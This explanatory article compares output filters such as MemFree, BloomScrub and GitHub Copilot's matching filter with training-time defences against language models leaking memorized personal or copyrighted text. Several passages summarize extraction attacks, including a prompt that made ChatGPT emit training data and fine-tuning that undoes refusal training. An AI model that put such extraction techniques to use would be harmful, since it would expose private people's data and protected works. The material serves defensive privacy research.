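# Output filtering as a defence against training data leakage in language models

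## How language models leak training data and where an output filter acts

Output filtering is a way to stop a language model from showing users private or copyrighted text that it memorized during training. The filter, a separate program, checks the model's output before the user sees it and blocks, masks or rewrites parts of it, without changing the model. Other defences change the training data or the training process, and researchers disagree about how effective a filter can be without them.

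A matching filter compares generated text with the training set or another list of protected texts. Other filters use a detector, a program that marks personal data or secrets by their form or context, without using the training set. Personal data, often called PII (personally identifiable information), is information that identifies a person or can be linked to one, such as a name, phone number or diagnosis. A secret is a credential that gives access to a system, such as a password or API key.

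### Why some training text stays in the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the best possible solution to the training task is to memorize what follows every passage in the training set.

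GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicted its training text on average only about 10% better than text it had never processed. Some passages have anomalously low prediction error, however, and these are the ones a model can reproduce word for word. Many people were therefore wrong to take such small average gaps to mean that large models store next to nothing. Earlier estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) put the memorized share of training sequences between 0.1% and 10%, and no single figure holds for all models.

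Repetition, model size and prompt length have the most effect on leakage. Repetition within a single document can be enough for a model to leak the repeated text. One document in GPT-2's training set listed the same web addresses over and over, each a different number of times. The largest version of the model reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none of them unless the researchers supplied part of the address.

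The standard reference on model size and memorization is *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Carlini, Lee and colleagues. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which come in several sizes and share one public training set. A tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages the model could reproduce by 19 percentage points. Larger models might just be better at guessing, so the researchers ran the same passages through GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model memorizing more than a 1-billion-parameter one after training under the same conditions.

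Prompt length is a different sort of factor, because it changes what comes out and leaves what is stored alone. With 50 tokens of the original text as a prompt, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the continuation for 33% of the passages; with 450 tokens it did so for 65%. (These are not shares of the whole training set. The researchers had deliberately weighted the sample towards heavily repeated text.)

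Models do not always memorize repeated text. *Apertus* (2025) reports that two open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters showed no more verbatim memorization of text repeated up to 128 times than of books they had not been trained on. Their developers had changed the training objective so that it skips some tokens.

### Three words for three different things

A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reproduce it exactly or almost exactly from the model's weights. Extraction is when someone deliberately gets the model to output memorized data. Regurgitation is when the model outputs memorized data, whether or not the user wanted it. These definitions largely follow those of Cooper and Grimmelmann in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). They argue that memorization happens during training and that regurgitation is only a symptom of it.

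When the New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over near-copies of its articles, OpenAI answered that the newspaper must have manipulated the model or picked its examples from many attempts. If so, the outputs were extraction, but the articles would still have been in the weights before anyone prompted the model.

### The 50-token test

Researchers can't read memorized text directly from a model's weights, so they test for it by giving the model 50 tokens of a passage from its training set and checking whether it produces exactly the next 50. Carlini, Lee and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

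The threshold is as high as 50 tokens because short matches can happen by chance. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested an open model on Wikipedia passages from its training set and on matched passages written after its training had ended. With a target of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, which it cannot have memorized, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. They also show that reproducing a target is not evidence of memorization if the prompt already contains it, since a capable model will copy any text on request.

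Researchers disagree about how far a match can be trusted. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a small model still completed a significant fraction of 25-token passages after the experimenters had removed them from its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to similar findings on the grounds that near-copies of the passages probably remained in the data. For 50-token matches, their own comparison looks like the better evidence.

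The result of an extraction test also depends on what else is in the prompt. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, scored 50,000 web passages on three open models, with each passage preceded by nothing, a related document, or an unrelated one. Strongly memorized passages stayed extractable in all three conditions, but the added text changed the result for borderline ones. It suppressed more of these than it exposed, but a test on bare passages would miss those that became extractable only with the added text.

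The classic test for memorization uses greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt always gets the same answer. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a user can ask again. If a model produces a passage with probability q on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a passage that greedy decoding misses because one token in the middle is only the second most probable. Random sampling produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so it takes about six tries on average to see it, or 17 for a 95% chance.

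On a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the sampled passages from a mid-sized open model, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%. The greedy test therefore understates what a patient attacker can get. It also overstates what a person who asks once is likely to see. When passages counted as extracted only if they were almost certain (99.9%) to appear, the model needed more than 169 tries per passage before the extraction rate approached the greedy figure.

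### Two early studies

A 2020 study of GPT-2 made training data extraction a practical concern. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from the model, ranked them by signs of memorization, and picked 1,800 to check. They searched the web for each one, and OpenAI then compared them with the training data. This confirmed 604 as training text. Most were mundane, such as news, log files and licence terms, but 46 named private individuals or others outside the news, and 32 held contact details, including one person's full name, address, email, phone and fax number. The harm was small because GPT-2's training data came from the public web, but the worry was that the next model might train on something private.

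Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. At first, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a 50-token copy of known web text, which made it look like the most private model they had tested. They then found a kind of prompt that made the model drop its chat style and emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. For $200 in fees, they collected over 10,000 distinct memorized passages, which they verified against nine terabytes of web text. Of the outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained memorized personal data. The prompt did not work on any other production model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

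The more lasting result concerns refusal training, which is extra training after the main run that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It is usually combined with training to respond in a chat style. Nasr and colleagues ran the ordinary test on 1,000 long passages that they knew ChatGPT had memorized, because it had just produced them. The chat model completed 3.5% of them, compared with 75% for a sister model without the chat training, even though the extra training had not removed the text.

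The 50-token test prompts the model with real training text, which an outsider would seldom have. In the same study, prompts made without access to the training set still extracted 35% of the passages that the test had flagged for one open model, plus some that it had missed.

Both studies used old models, but newer models still regurgitate training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions verbatim or nearly verbatim.

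### One phone number, from web page to user

In a hypothetical example, a piano teacher puts her phone number, 555-0142, on a web page for her pupils. Forty local directories copy the page, and a crawler collects all the copies for a training set.

Deduplication acts at this point by removing repeated or nearly repeated text before training, so the number would appear in the training data once or a few times instead of forty. Differential privacy (DP) acts during training and mathematically limits how much any one training record can change what the trained model does. If the developer uses neither, the number is in the trained model's weights in the sense that the teacher's name followed by "call" makes those seven digits very probable. Taking the page down afterwards does not change the model. GPT-2 reproduced material that had already disappeared from the web pages it came from.

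Refusal training then changes the weights again so that the model tends to decline when someone asks for a private person's phone number, but the number can remain in the weights.

Suppose a user asks about piano lessons in a town, and the model generates a paragraph containing a phone number from its training data. The output filter checks the paragraph before the user sees it. A detector would pick out the digits because they look like a phone number, and a matching filter would do so if the number is on its list. Either filter would then mask the number, leaving a gap in the text. Filtering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may produce the number again in response to a later request, and the filter would have to catch it again.

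### Leaks that do not come from the weights

If a user pastes in an email and asks for a summary, a phone number in the reply most likely came from the prompt. The same is true of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Such copying is easy to mistake for training data leakage. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tried to extract Enron email addresses and phone numbers from three open models over ten-turn conversations. They found that 29–53% of the apparent leaks were already in the model's input, and excluded these from their count.

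Retrieved text also affects how much memorised training data a model outputs. In the same experiments, adding Wikipedia passages cut real leaks by 74–83% when the system discarded earlier turns of the conversation, but by only 26–38% when it kept them. Random passages of the same length produced much of this reduction, so most of the benefit depended little on the passages being relevant.

A filter faces different problems depending on whether leaked text comes from the training data or from the model's input. A detector cannot tell the source of a number from its form, so it may mask one that the user has just typed in. A filter that matches output only against the training set will miss a number from a company's private files. Deduplication and differential privacy cannot prevent that leak either, since the files were never in the training set. Leaks from the input are not training data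 leakage, but they can be serious. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) deals with details, such as a pregnancy, that a provider stores about a user and places in the model's input.

### Who is asking, and what "mitigate" means

How much a filter helps depends on who is using the model. Ordinary users have no interest in the training set, but they can still encounter text memorized from it. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues noticed a memorized passage among 1,000 sample texts that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3.

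An outsider who can only query the model may be determined enough to send thousands of queries, but sees only the output that the filter lets through.

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without the output filter, because the filter is part of the system around the model. This person may be an employee, a thief, or anyone who has downloaded an open model. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that further training on new data can also undo a model's chat behaviour and make it output memorized text again. Researchers have used this method to recover pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT without holding its weights, so a customer whom a provider allows to train a model further has more access than an outsider but less than someone with the weights.

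People also mean different things by saying a defence "mitigates" leakage. They may mean that ordinary use produces memorized text less often. A filter can achieve this and still fail against someone deliberately trying to extract that text.

A defence may make extraction more expensive. The passages extracted from ChatGPT cost at most two cents each. Hayes and colleagues suggest measuring risk by the number of queries an attacker needs, and a provider could then try to limit each user to fewer than that. Some memorized text needs no limit because it is so unlikely to appear. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a passage with a probability of 10^−21 per try, which would take about 3 × 10^21 tries to see with 95% confidence. They would therefore call text "extractably memorized" only if it comes out within a realistic number of queries.

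Or they may mean a guarantee, a limit that holds against every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Differential privacy offers this if the developer applies it to the right unit of data, such as everything one person wrote. Testing a filter against known attacks cannot establish such a guarantee. Carlini and colleagues listed output filtering as a possible defence in 2020, but only "if such content can be reliably detected".

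## The case for filtering outputs

The argument for filters is strongest when the output is a word-for-word copy of a known text, because software can detect such copies reliably. A filter that compares outputs against a complete list of these texts will block every exact copy.

### Why filter a model that is already trained

If a developer learns after training that a large model has memorized a newspaper's archive, it can't delete the archive from the weights as it would delete a file, and retraining can take weeks or months. A provider with a matching filter can add the archive to the filter's list, and the filter then checks every answer against it. This works even on a model that someone else trained years ago, and the provider can remove the archive from the list if the newspaper later agrees to a licence.

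Supporters of filtering also point out that the other defences leave gaps. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, note that a model can still memorize a passage after deduplication has left only one copy. Differential privacy offers a privacy guarantee, but at the time it made models worse, and no leading large model used it.

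A filter also preserves the model's knowledge. US copyright law protects the wording of an article but generally not the facts in it, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) base their argument on that distinction in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*. They object to "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget a text, because the facts tend to be lost along with the wording. With a filter, a model can't reproduce a newspaper's election report but can still answer a question about who won.

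### Rejecting an answer and generating again

The simplest filter checks the finished answer and discards it if it contains a copy of training data. The model then generates another answer with different random choices. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring.

Regenerating a blocked answer works well when the model copied by chance. If the model copies with probability q on each try, it needs 1/(1 − q) tries on average to produce an acceptable answer. That is 1.25 tries for q = 0.2, too few for a user to notice, but 100 tries for q = 0.99. Under greedy decoding the model gives the same answer every time, so if the first is blocked, the loop never ends. Nothing leaks, but the user gets no answer, and this happens with the passages the model has memorized best.

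A filter catches more copying if it searches the training set for short pieces of an answer instead of the whole answer. A search for the whole answer misses one that copies forty tokens and then diverges from the source, because the complete string appears nowhere in the training data. Ippolito and colleagues observe that models often produce such answers. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, words or characters, and a filter that looks up every short n-gram in the answer will catch the forty copied tokens whatever comes after them.

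### MemFree decoding

Ippolito and colleagues moved the check inside the generation loop with MemFree decoding, which tests each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete an n-gram from the training set, the program sets that token's probability to zero and picks from the remaining tokens, so the model never has to restart the answer.

Suppose the training set is a single sentence, "The old lighthouse keeper painted his door green every spring", each word is a token, and n is 4. The list then holds seven 4-grams, from "The old lighthouse keeper" to "door green every spring".

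A user types "The old lighthouse". The model gives "keeper" a probability of 80% and "caretaker" 10%, with the other 10% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. "The old lighthouse keeper" is on the list, so the program removes "keeper" and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%, which raises "caretaker" to 50%. It might then pick "caretaker".

The model now returns to the memorized sentence and proposes "painted", "his" and "door". All three pass, because each completes a 4-gram that contains "caretaker" and so isn't on the list. The model then proposes "green", which would complete "painted his door green". That 4-gram is on the list, so the program blocks "green", and the model's next choice is "blue". Nothing blocks "every" or "spring", and the result is "The old lighthouse caretaker painted his door blue every spring".

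No run of four words in that sentence comes from the training set. The longest copied runs, "The old lighthouse" and "painted his door", have three words, and in general MemFree limits copying to n − 1 tokens in a row. The limit also covers runs that begin in the user's prompt, as this one did. (Eight of the ten words are still the original ones, and Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree partly to show that a perfect filter for exact copies can give "a false sense of privacy".)

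The program needs only one lookup per candidate token, for the n-gram ending in that token, because it has already checked the earlier n-grams. The method works with any way of picking tokens, because the program removes the forbidden tokens first.

The researchers tested MemFree with n = 10 on the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, about 800 GB of text. Because the Pile is public, they could build the filter's list from the real training set. MemFree reduced the number of test passages that the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four. To save space, the researchers had listed only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile. The four passages were rarer than that, so a full list would have blocked them. MemFree had to change fewer than five tokens in most of the 50-token outputs.

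### Storing the list in a Bloom filter

MemFree stores its list in a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports an item that is not there. MemFree checks the list at every token, and training sets can run to terabytes, so searching the text itself would be far too slow.

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all initially 0, with k hash functions that each turn an n-gram into a position in the row. To add an n-gram, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To look one up, it computes the positions again and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the n-gram was never added, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all are 1, the n-gram was probably added, but other n-grams may have set the same bits.

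After N items, the chance of such a false positive is approximately

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

The best number of hash functions is k = (m/N) ln 2, which leaves about half the bits set. Putting that back into the formula gives the number of bits per item:

m/N = −ln p / (ln 2)²

For an error rate of 1%, −ln p is 4.605 and (ln 2)² is 0.480, so each item takes about 9.6 bits and the best k is 7 after rounding. A billion n-grams take 9.6 billion bits, or 1.2 GB. An error rate of 0.1% would take 14.4 bits per item, or 1.8 GB. The length of the n-grams doesn't affect these sizes. Stored as plain text, a billion 10-grams at around 40 characters each would take about 40 GB.

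Ippolito and colleagues used seven hash functions and an error rate of about 1%. Their filter for the Pile's repeated 10-grams took 1.6 GB, and one for all its 10-grams would have taken 40.5 GB. By the formula, these sizes correspond to roughly 1.3 billion and 34 billion n-grams. Either filter would fit in the memory of one server.

The filter is also fast. One processor core did 10,000 lookups in 49.8 milliseconds, or about 5 microseconds each. A 50-token output needed 42 lookups on average, which adds about 0.2 milliseconds. If adding an n-gram takes as long as looking one up, a single core could add a billion in under an hour and a half, so the claim that a provider can update a filter within a day is realistic. Removing a text is harder because many n-grams share each bit. Clearing the bits of one would make the filter miss others, so the provider has to rebuild the filter or keep a separate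 one for each publisher.

The filter may block an n-gram that isn't on the list, but it never lets a listed one through. How much a false positive matters depends on how the system responds to it. MemFree only swaps one word. A filter that threw away the whole answer at the first hit would be useless at a 1% error rate, since a 500-token answer contains 491 10-grams and the chance that none of them triggers a false alarm is 0.99^491, or about 0.7%. At one error in a million, the same filter would wrongly reject about one such answer in 2,000, but it would need three times the memory.

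### Choosing n

The filter blocks common phrases if n is small, but a larger n lets longer copied runs through and usually means storing more distinct n-grams. Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens by looking at examples, and they call the choice conservative. For instance, it blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

They also measured how much harm a filter with n = 10 could do by running the reference answers of standard language tests through it. These are worst-case figures, because a model can usually word a correct answer differently. On a test of summarizing US bills, 88.6% of the reference summaries contained at least one 10-gram that the filter would block. Many of these 10-grams were names of statutes, which a summary can hardly avoid. On tests with short answers, the figure was about 1% or less.

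Two other results have less to do with copying. In a set of restaurant descriptions, 88.9% of the reference answers triggered the filter, but only 1.0% of their 10-grams did. The filter's own error rate is also 1.0%, so nearly all of those hits were presumably false alarms. On a Russian test, 42.9% of the 10-grams triggered the filter. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is suited to English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens of Russian may be only a few words, and the filter blocks ordinary phrases. An n that works for one language can be much too small for another.

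A provider can reduce these drawbacks by leaving statutes and Wikipedia off the list, spending more to lower the error rate, or raising n, which also weakens the guarantee.

### Rewriting instead of blocking

MemFree filters output one token at a time, which can degrade the text. Zhang and colleagues found stray spaces and missing word endings in its output. Their method, BloomScrub, repairs the answer after the model has finished writing it.

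A program slides a window of 25 characters along the answer, one character at a time, and looks up each window in a Bloom filter built from the protected texts. It ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. It then joins consecutive hits into one quote, so 36 hits in a row make a quote of 25 + 36 − 1 = 60 characters. If a quote reaches a set length, such as 50 characters, the system sends the answer and the quotes it found to a second language model, with an instruction to reword the quotes. The system then checks the new version and repeats the cycle if necessary. If a long quote remains after a fixed number of rounds, the system can decline to answer.

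Joining the hits also removes false alarms, because a 50-character quote needs 26 hits in a row, which chance errors will almost never produce.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on NewsSpan, a set of 28,000 New York Times articles. This training made copying much more likely than in normal use. They then gave the model the first 200 tokens of each article and compared its answer with the next 200. They repeated the test on 10,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles from NewsQA. The table gives the longest character sequence that any answer shared with the real continuation, and the model's score on factual questions about the NewsSpan articles.

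| Defence | Longest shared sequence, NewsSpan | Longest shared sequence, NewsQA | Score on factual questions, NewsSpan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 542 | 575 | 44.2% |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 47.9% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8% |

The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text, was one that a commercial developer had used against copying. It did not improve the worst case on NewsSpan, and the worst case on NewsQA was longer with it than without it. R-CAD retrieves a protected passage and lowers the probability of the tokens that the passage makes more likely. It helped somewhat but sometimes produced garbled words. BloomScrub had the shortest copies on both sets and preserved almost all factual knowledge, as its supporters would predict of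 a method that changes only wording.

These figures compare each answer only with its own article. When the researchers searched all of NewsSpan for matches, 10.9% of BloomScrub's answers still contained a quote of more than 50 characters. Practically none contained one of more than 100, compared with about a fifth of the answers without any defence. Many of the remaining quotes contained long names. One name in the NewsQA articles, "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", is 62 characters long, and there is no good way to reword it.

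With the option to decline switched on, the 10.9% fell to zero. Roughly one answer in nine must therefore have become a refusal, and the average relevance score dropped from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5. That is a noticeable loss, but the model had been trained on the same articles it was asked to continue, so an ordinary user should see far fewer refusals.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues call BloomScrub "certified", meaning that if the system declines to answer whenever a long quote remains, no answer contains a verbatim run longer than the threshold from the texts in the Bloom filter.

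A quote of L characters, where L is at least 25, contains L − 24 windows of 25 characters. All of them are stored in the filter, and a Bloom filter never misses a stored item, so every window is a hit. The program joins the hits to recover the whole quote and withholds the answer if the quote is too long.

The main advantage of a matching filter is probably that it works regardless of the prompt. It checks only the output, so it blocks any listed passage that the model reproduces verbatim. Refusal training lacks this advantage, which is why Nasr and colleagues could get around it in ChatGPT with an unusual prompt.

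However, the certificate holds only if the system can decline to answer; otherwise, the filter just performs well on average. The certificate covers only the texts put into the filter, and it applies to each answer separately. It does not cover paraphrase, and Zhang and colleagues consider a certified method for that an open problem.

The guarantee also protects personal data much less well than passages of text, because it doesn't cover short strings. A phone number such as 555-0142 has only eight characters, so a filter that matches 25-character windows will miss it when the model puts it into a new sentence. A filter that matches ten-token n-grams has the same weakness. A provider could list phone numbers as separate items, but someone would first have to find them all, which in practice requires a detector.

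### GitHub Copilot's filter

The best-documented matching filter in wide use is in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, introduced that June, to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. Ippolito and colleagues reported the same approximate length that year and noted that GitHub had not published the exact method. *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, a later guide by Salva, a GitHub vice president, gives the threshold as 65 lexemes (small units of code, such as variable names or operators), or about 150 characters.

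GitHub Copilot users can still choose in their settings whether to allow or block suggestions that match public code. With "Block" on, GitHub checks each suggestion together with the code around it, about 150 characters in all, and withholds it if there is "a match, or a near match". Because the check includes the surrounding code, a short suggestion can count as a match if it completes a copied function. According to GitHub, less than 1% of suggestions match public code.

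The filter searches an index of all the public repositories on GitHub.com, where a repository is a project's folder of files. The index covers billions of files, and the system has only 10 to 20 milliseconds to search them. It leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it is not a copy of any model's training set. Files that people deleted in a hurry are the most likely to contain a password. If a programmer published such a file by mistake and deleted it before GitHub last built the index, a model may have memorized the file while the filter has no record of it.

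GitHub no longer treats blocking as the only remedy. In 2022 it wrote that blocking did not suit every use, because developers also wanted to know where matching code came from. The following year GitHub (2023) began testing a version that shows each match with the repositories that contain it, and users who allow matches now get these references.

GitHub also backs the filter financially. According to Salva, it will defend business customers against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions if they have set the filter to "Block". GitHub later extended this promise to business customers who allow matches and comply with the licences cited. GitHub would be unlikely to take on this risk if it expected the filter to fail often, although Salva also describes the underlying risk of infringement as low.

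However, the filter does not cover all of Copilot, which now includes agents that write code largely on their own. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) states that the coding agent does not support the "Block" setting. Even if a customer has chosen "Block", the agent still delivers matching code and highlights it in the session log. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents has similar warnings about the command-line version of Copilot and about Spark, a tool that builds whole apps. Spark also doesn't provide a reference to the original code. "Block" therefore protects customers much less when an agent writes the code than when Copilot suggests it in the editor, and a person may never look at each line the agent writes.

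### What other developers state

Microsoft sells matching as a service that other companies can apply to the output of any language model. Its text filter covers song lyrics, news, recipes and selected web content, currently just the medical site webmd.com. It has no category for novels. The filter should flag more than 200 characters from a news article or more than 11 words from a song, a difference that makes sense given how short songs are.

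Microsoft's code filter uses the matching system that GitHub developed for Copilot. Microsoft warns that the filter's index stops at 6 April 2023, so code added to GitHub since then will pass. A provider could update such a list within a day, as supporters of filtering say, but Microsoft has let this one fall years behind. Anyone who relies on such a filter should ask when its operator last updated the list, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything newer.

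Google's filter can stop an answer partway through. Google Cloud's *FinishReason* lists the reasons a model may stop generating, including "RECITATION", which means the system flagged the response for "unauthorized citations". The definition gives no length threshold and does not identify the texts the system compares responses with.

Amazon's coding tool Kiro handles code that resembles public code mainly by crediting the source. Kiro's *Code references*, updated in August 2026, describes a log that shows the public source of similar code. The feature is off by default, and a company's administrator can opt out of suggestions with references for all its users. The page does not explain how Kiro finds the matches.

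The evidence on Anthropic comes from a lawsuit that three authors brought against the company for copying their books to train its Claude models. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the judge assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorized their works almost verbatim. But Anthropic had placed software between the models and the public to filter both user inputs and model outputs. The order explains that, as a result, the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. The judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

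Because of the filter, Claude's outputs were not in dispute, even though the court assumed that the books were still in the weights. This strongly supports filtering as a legal defence, but it is weaker evidence that the filter works, because the plaintiffs did not contest that and the court had no reason to test it. The order also notes that neither side discussed any copies of the books that Anthropic might have used for the filtering software. A matching filter needs some record of the texts it protects, so the legal status of that record is still unsettled.

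## The case for protecting data during training

An output filter has to catch memorized text every time, because the text stays in the weights. Measures taken before or during training aim to keep it out of the weights. A model that never stored a phone number can reveal it only by a lucky guess. This is true however someone words the request, and whether they are a customer or hold a copy of the weights.

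The case for protecting data during training is strongest for open models, which anyone can run without a filter. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) stress this risk in *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* and argue that protection has to begin with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model goes through nearly all of its data. Starting at fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, is too late because the model still retains whatever it memorized earlier.

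### Removing repeated text

Exact deduplication looks for identical passages. In the version Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021, a program sorts every position in the training set by the text that follows it. This puts identical passages next to each other, and the program deletes repeats of 50 tokens or more.

Near-duplicate removal compares whole documents, since two copies of a web page often differ in a date or an advertisement. The usual tool is MinHash, which measures similarity as the number of n-grams two documents share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the program gives each document a short fingerprint. A hash function turns each of the document's n-grams into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest. Any n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have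 the smallest number, so the probability that the documents have the same minimum equals their similarity.

Suppose the program repeats this with 200 hash functions, divides the results into 20 groups of ten, and flags two documents if all ten numbers match in at least one group. The chance of flagging two documents with similarity s is 1 − (1 − s^10)^20, which is 99.98% at a similarity of 0.9, 44% at 0.7 and 2% at 0.5. The program therefore finds nearly all close copies and mostly ignores documents that only share some phrases.

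Neither method works well for short strings. If forty directories copy the piano teacher's whole page, MinHash will find the copies and the developer can keep one. But if each directory writes its own description and copies only her name and number, the pages are too different for MinHash and the shared string is far shorter than 50 tokens, so all forty occurrences stay in the training set.

In early work on longer passages, Lee and colleagues found that models trained on the original data produced about ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. *Merlin* (2026) cites their duplication rates as 6.7% for C4, a large collection of web pages, and 18.6% for the news collection RealNews. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also describes a 2022 study by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that doubling the copies of a passage more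 than doubles how often a model reproduces it. Removing half the copies should therefore reduce reproduction by more than half.

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) later reported a less encouraging result for deduplication. It compares two sets of Pythia models, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original Pile had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, and the models trained on the deduplicated copy memorized only slightly less than their counterparts, possibly because they went through their smaller training set one and a half times and so saw half of the text twice.

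Near-copies inside otherwise different documents are another problem. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of an artificial 100-token passage into a book, did the same with different passages in 99 other books, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on all 100 books. They then used membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training set. They scored the test by the probability that it ranks a passage from the training set above one that was not in it, so guessing scores 0.5.

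Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When the researchers replaced four tokens in each version, the score fell only to 0.87, and with 32 replaced it was still 0.68. Four changes spread evenly over 100 tokens leave no unbroken run of 50, so exact deduplication would keep all ten versions.

Such near-copies are common in real data. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated sequences that the researchers collected had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens changed. *Merlin* estimates that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. But membership inference is a more sensitive test than extraction, so a high score does not mean that the model would output the passage.

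### Why a single copy can be enough

Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each text, which a model can still memorize. The model can predict most text from general patterns, but no pattern helps it predict that a piano teacher's phone number is 555-0142, so it can only get better at predicting those digits by memorizing them.

A model may also train several times on text that appears only once in the collected data, because developers repeat the data or draw more heavily on sources they consider good. Timing also affects what a model memorizes. Xiong and colleagues cite studies in which models tended to forget text from early in training and became more prone to memorize even rare text towards the end.

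Memorization of data with little or no duplication seems to be rare, though *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies that found it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers in a model's fine-tuning data at different frequencies. They could extract none of them when each occurred once, 36% when each occurred five times and 90% when each occurred ten times.

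Finding zero leaks is only partly reassuring, because a test on 50 items would probably miss a leakage rate of one in a thousand. In a training set with a million phone numbers, that rate would expose a thousand people.

### Scrubbing the training text

Scrubbing means deleting or masking personal data in the training text before training. It uses the same kind of detector as an output filter, so it leaves in any personal data that such detectors miss.

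A newer variant works without identifying personal data. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) run the training text through a second language model that has not trained on the private data. This reference model gives an account number or a password a very low probability because it is hard to predict. The training program leaves these improbable stretches out of the training objective, so the new model still receives them as context for later tokens but is not trained to predict them.

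The OpenAI researchers tested this with 100 made-up private values, each appearing in 100 conversations about code. They trained an open 20-billion-parameter model on the conversations and simulated an attacker who knew roughly three quarters of each value and had 128 tries at the rest. After ordinary training, the attacker recovered 66.3% of the values. With the strictest masking, the attacker recovered 2.3%, and the model still did well on the coding tasks. OpenAI's own personal-data detector did little to reduce extraction in the same test.

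Surprise masking works best on code, where secrets stand out from their surroundings. It did much worse than a dedicated detector at finding personal data in general text, scoring 0.28 against 0.785 on a measure that combines recall with false alarms. It also comes with no guarantee, so a developer has to test it on each new kind of data.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits the effect of every record, whether or not anyone has recognized it as sensitive. The definition treats training as a procedure M with random steps, so that the same data can lead to different models. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

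Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any result. The number δ (delta), usually tiny, is an allowance for results that break this limit. Smaller values of either mean stronger protection.

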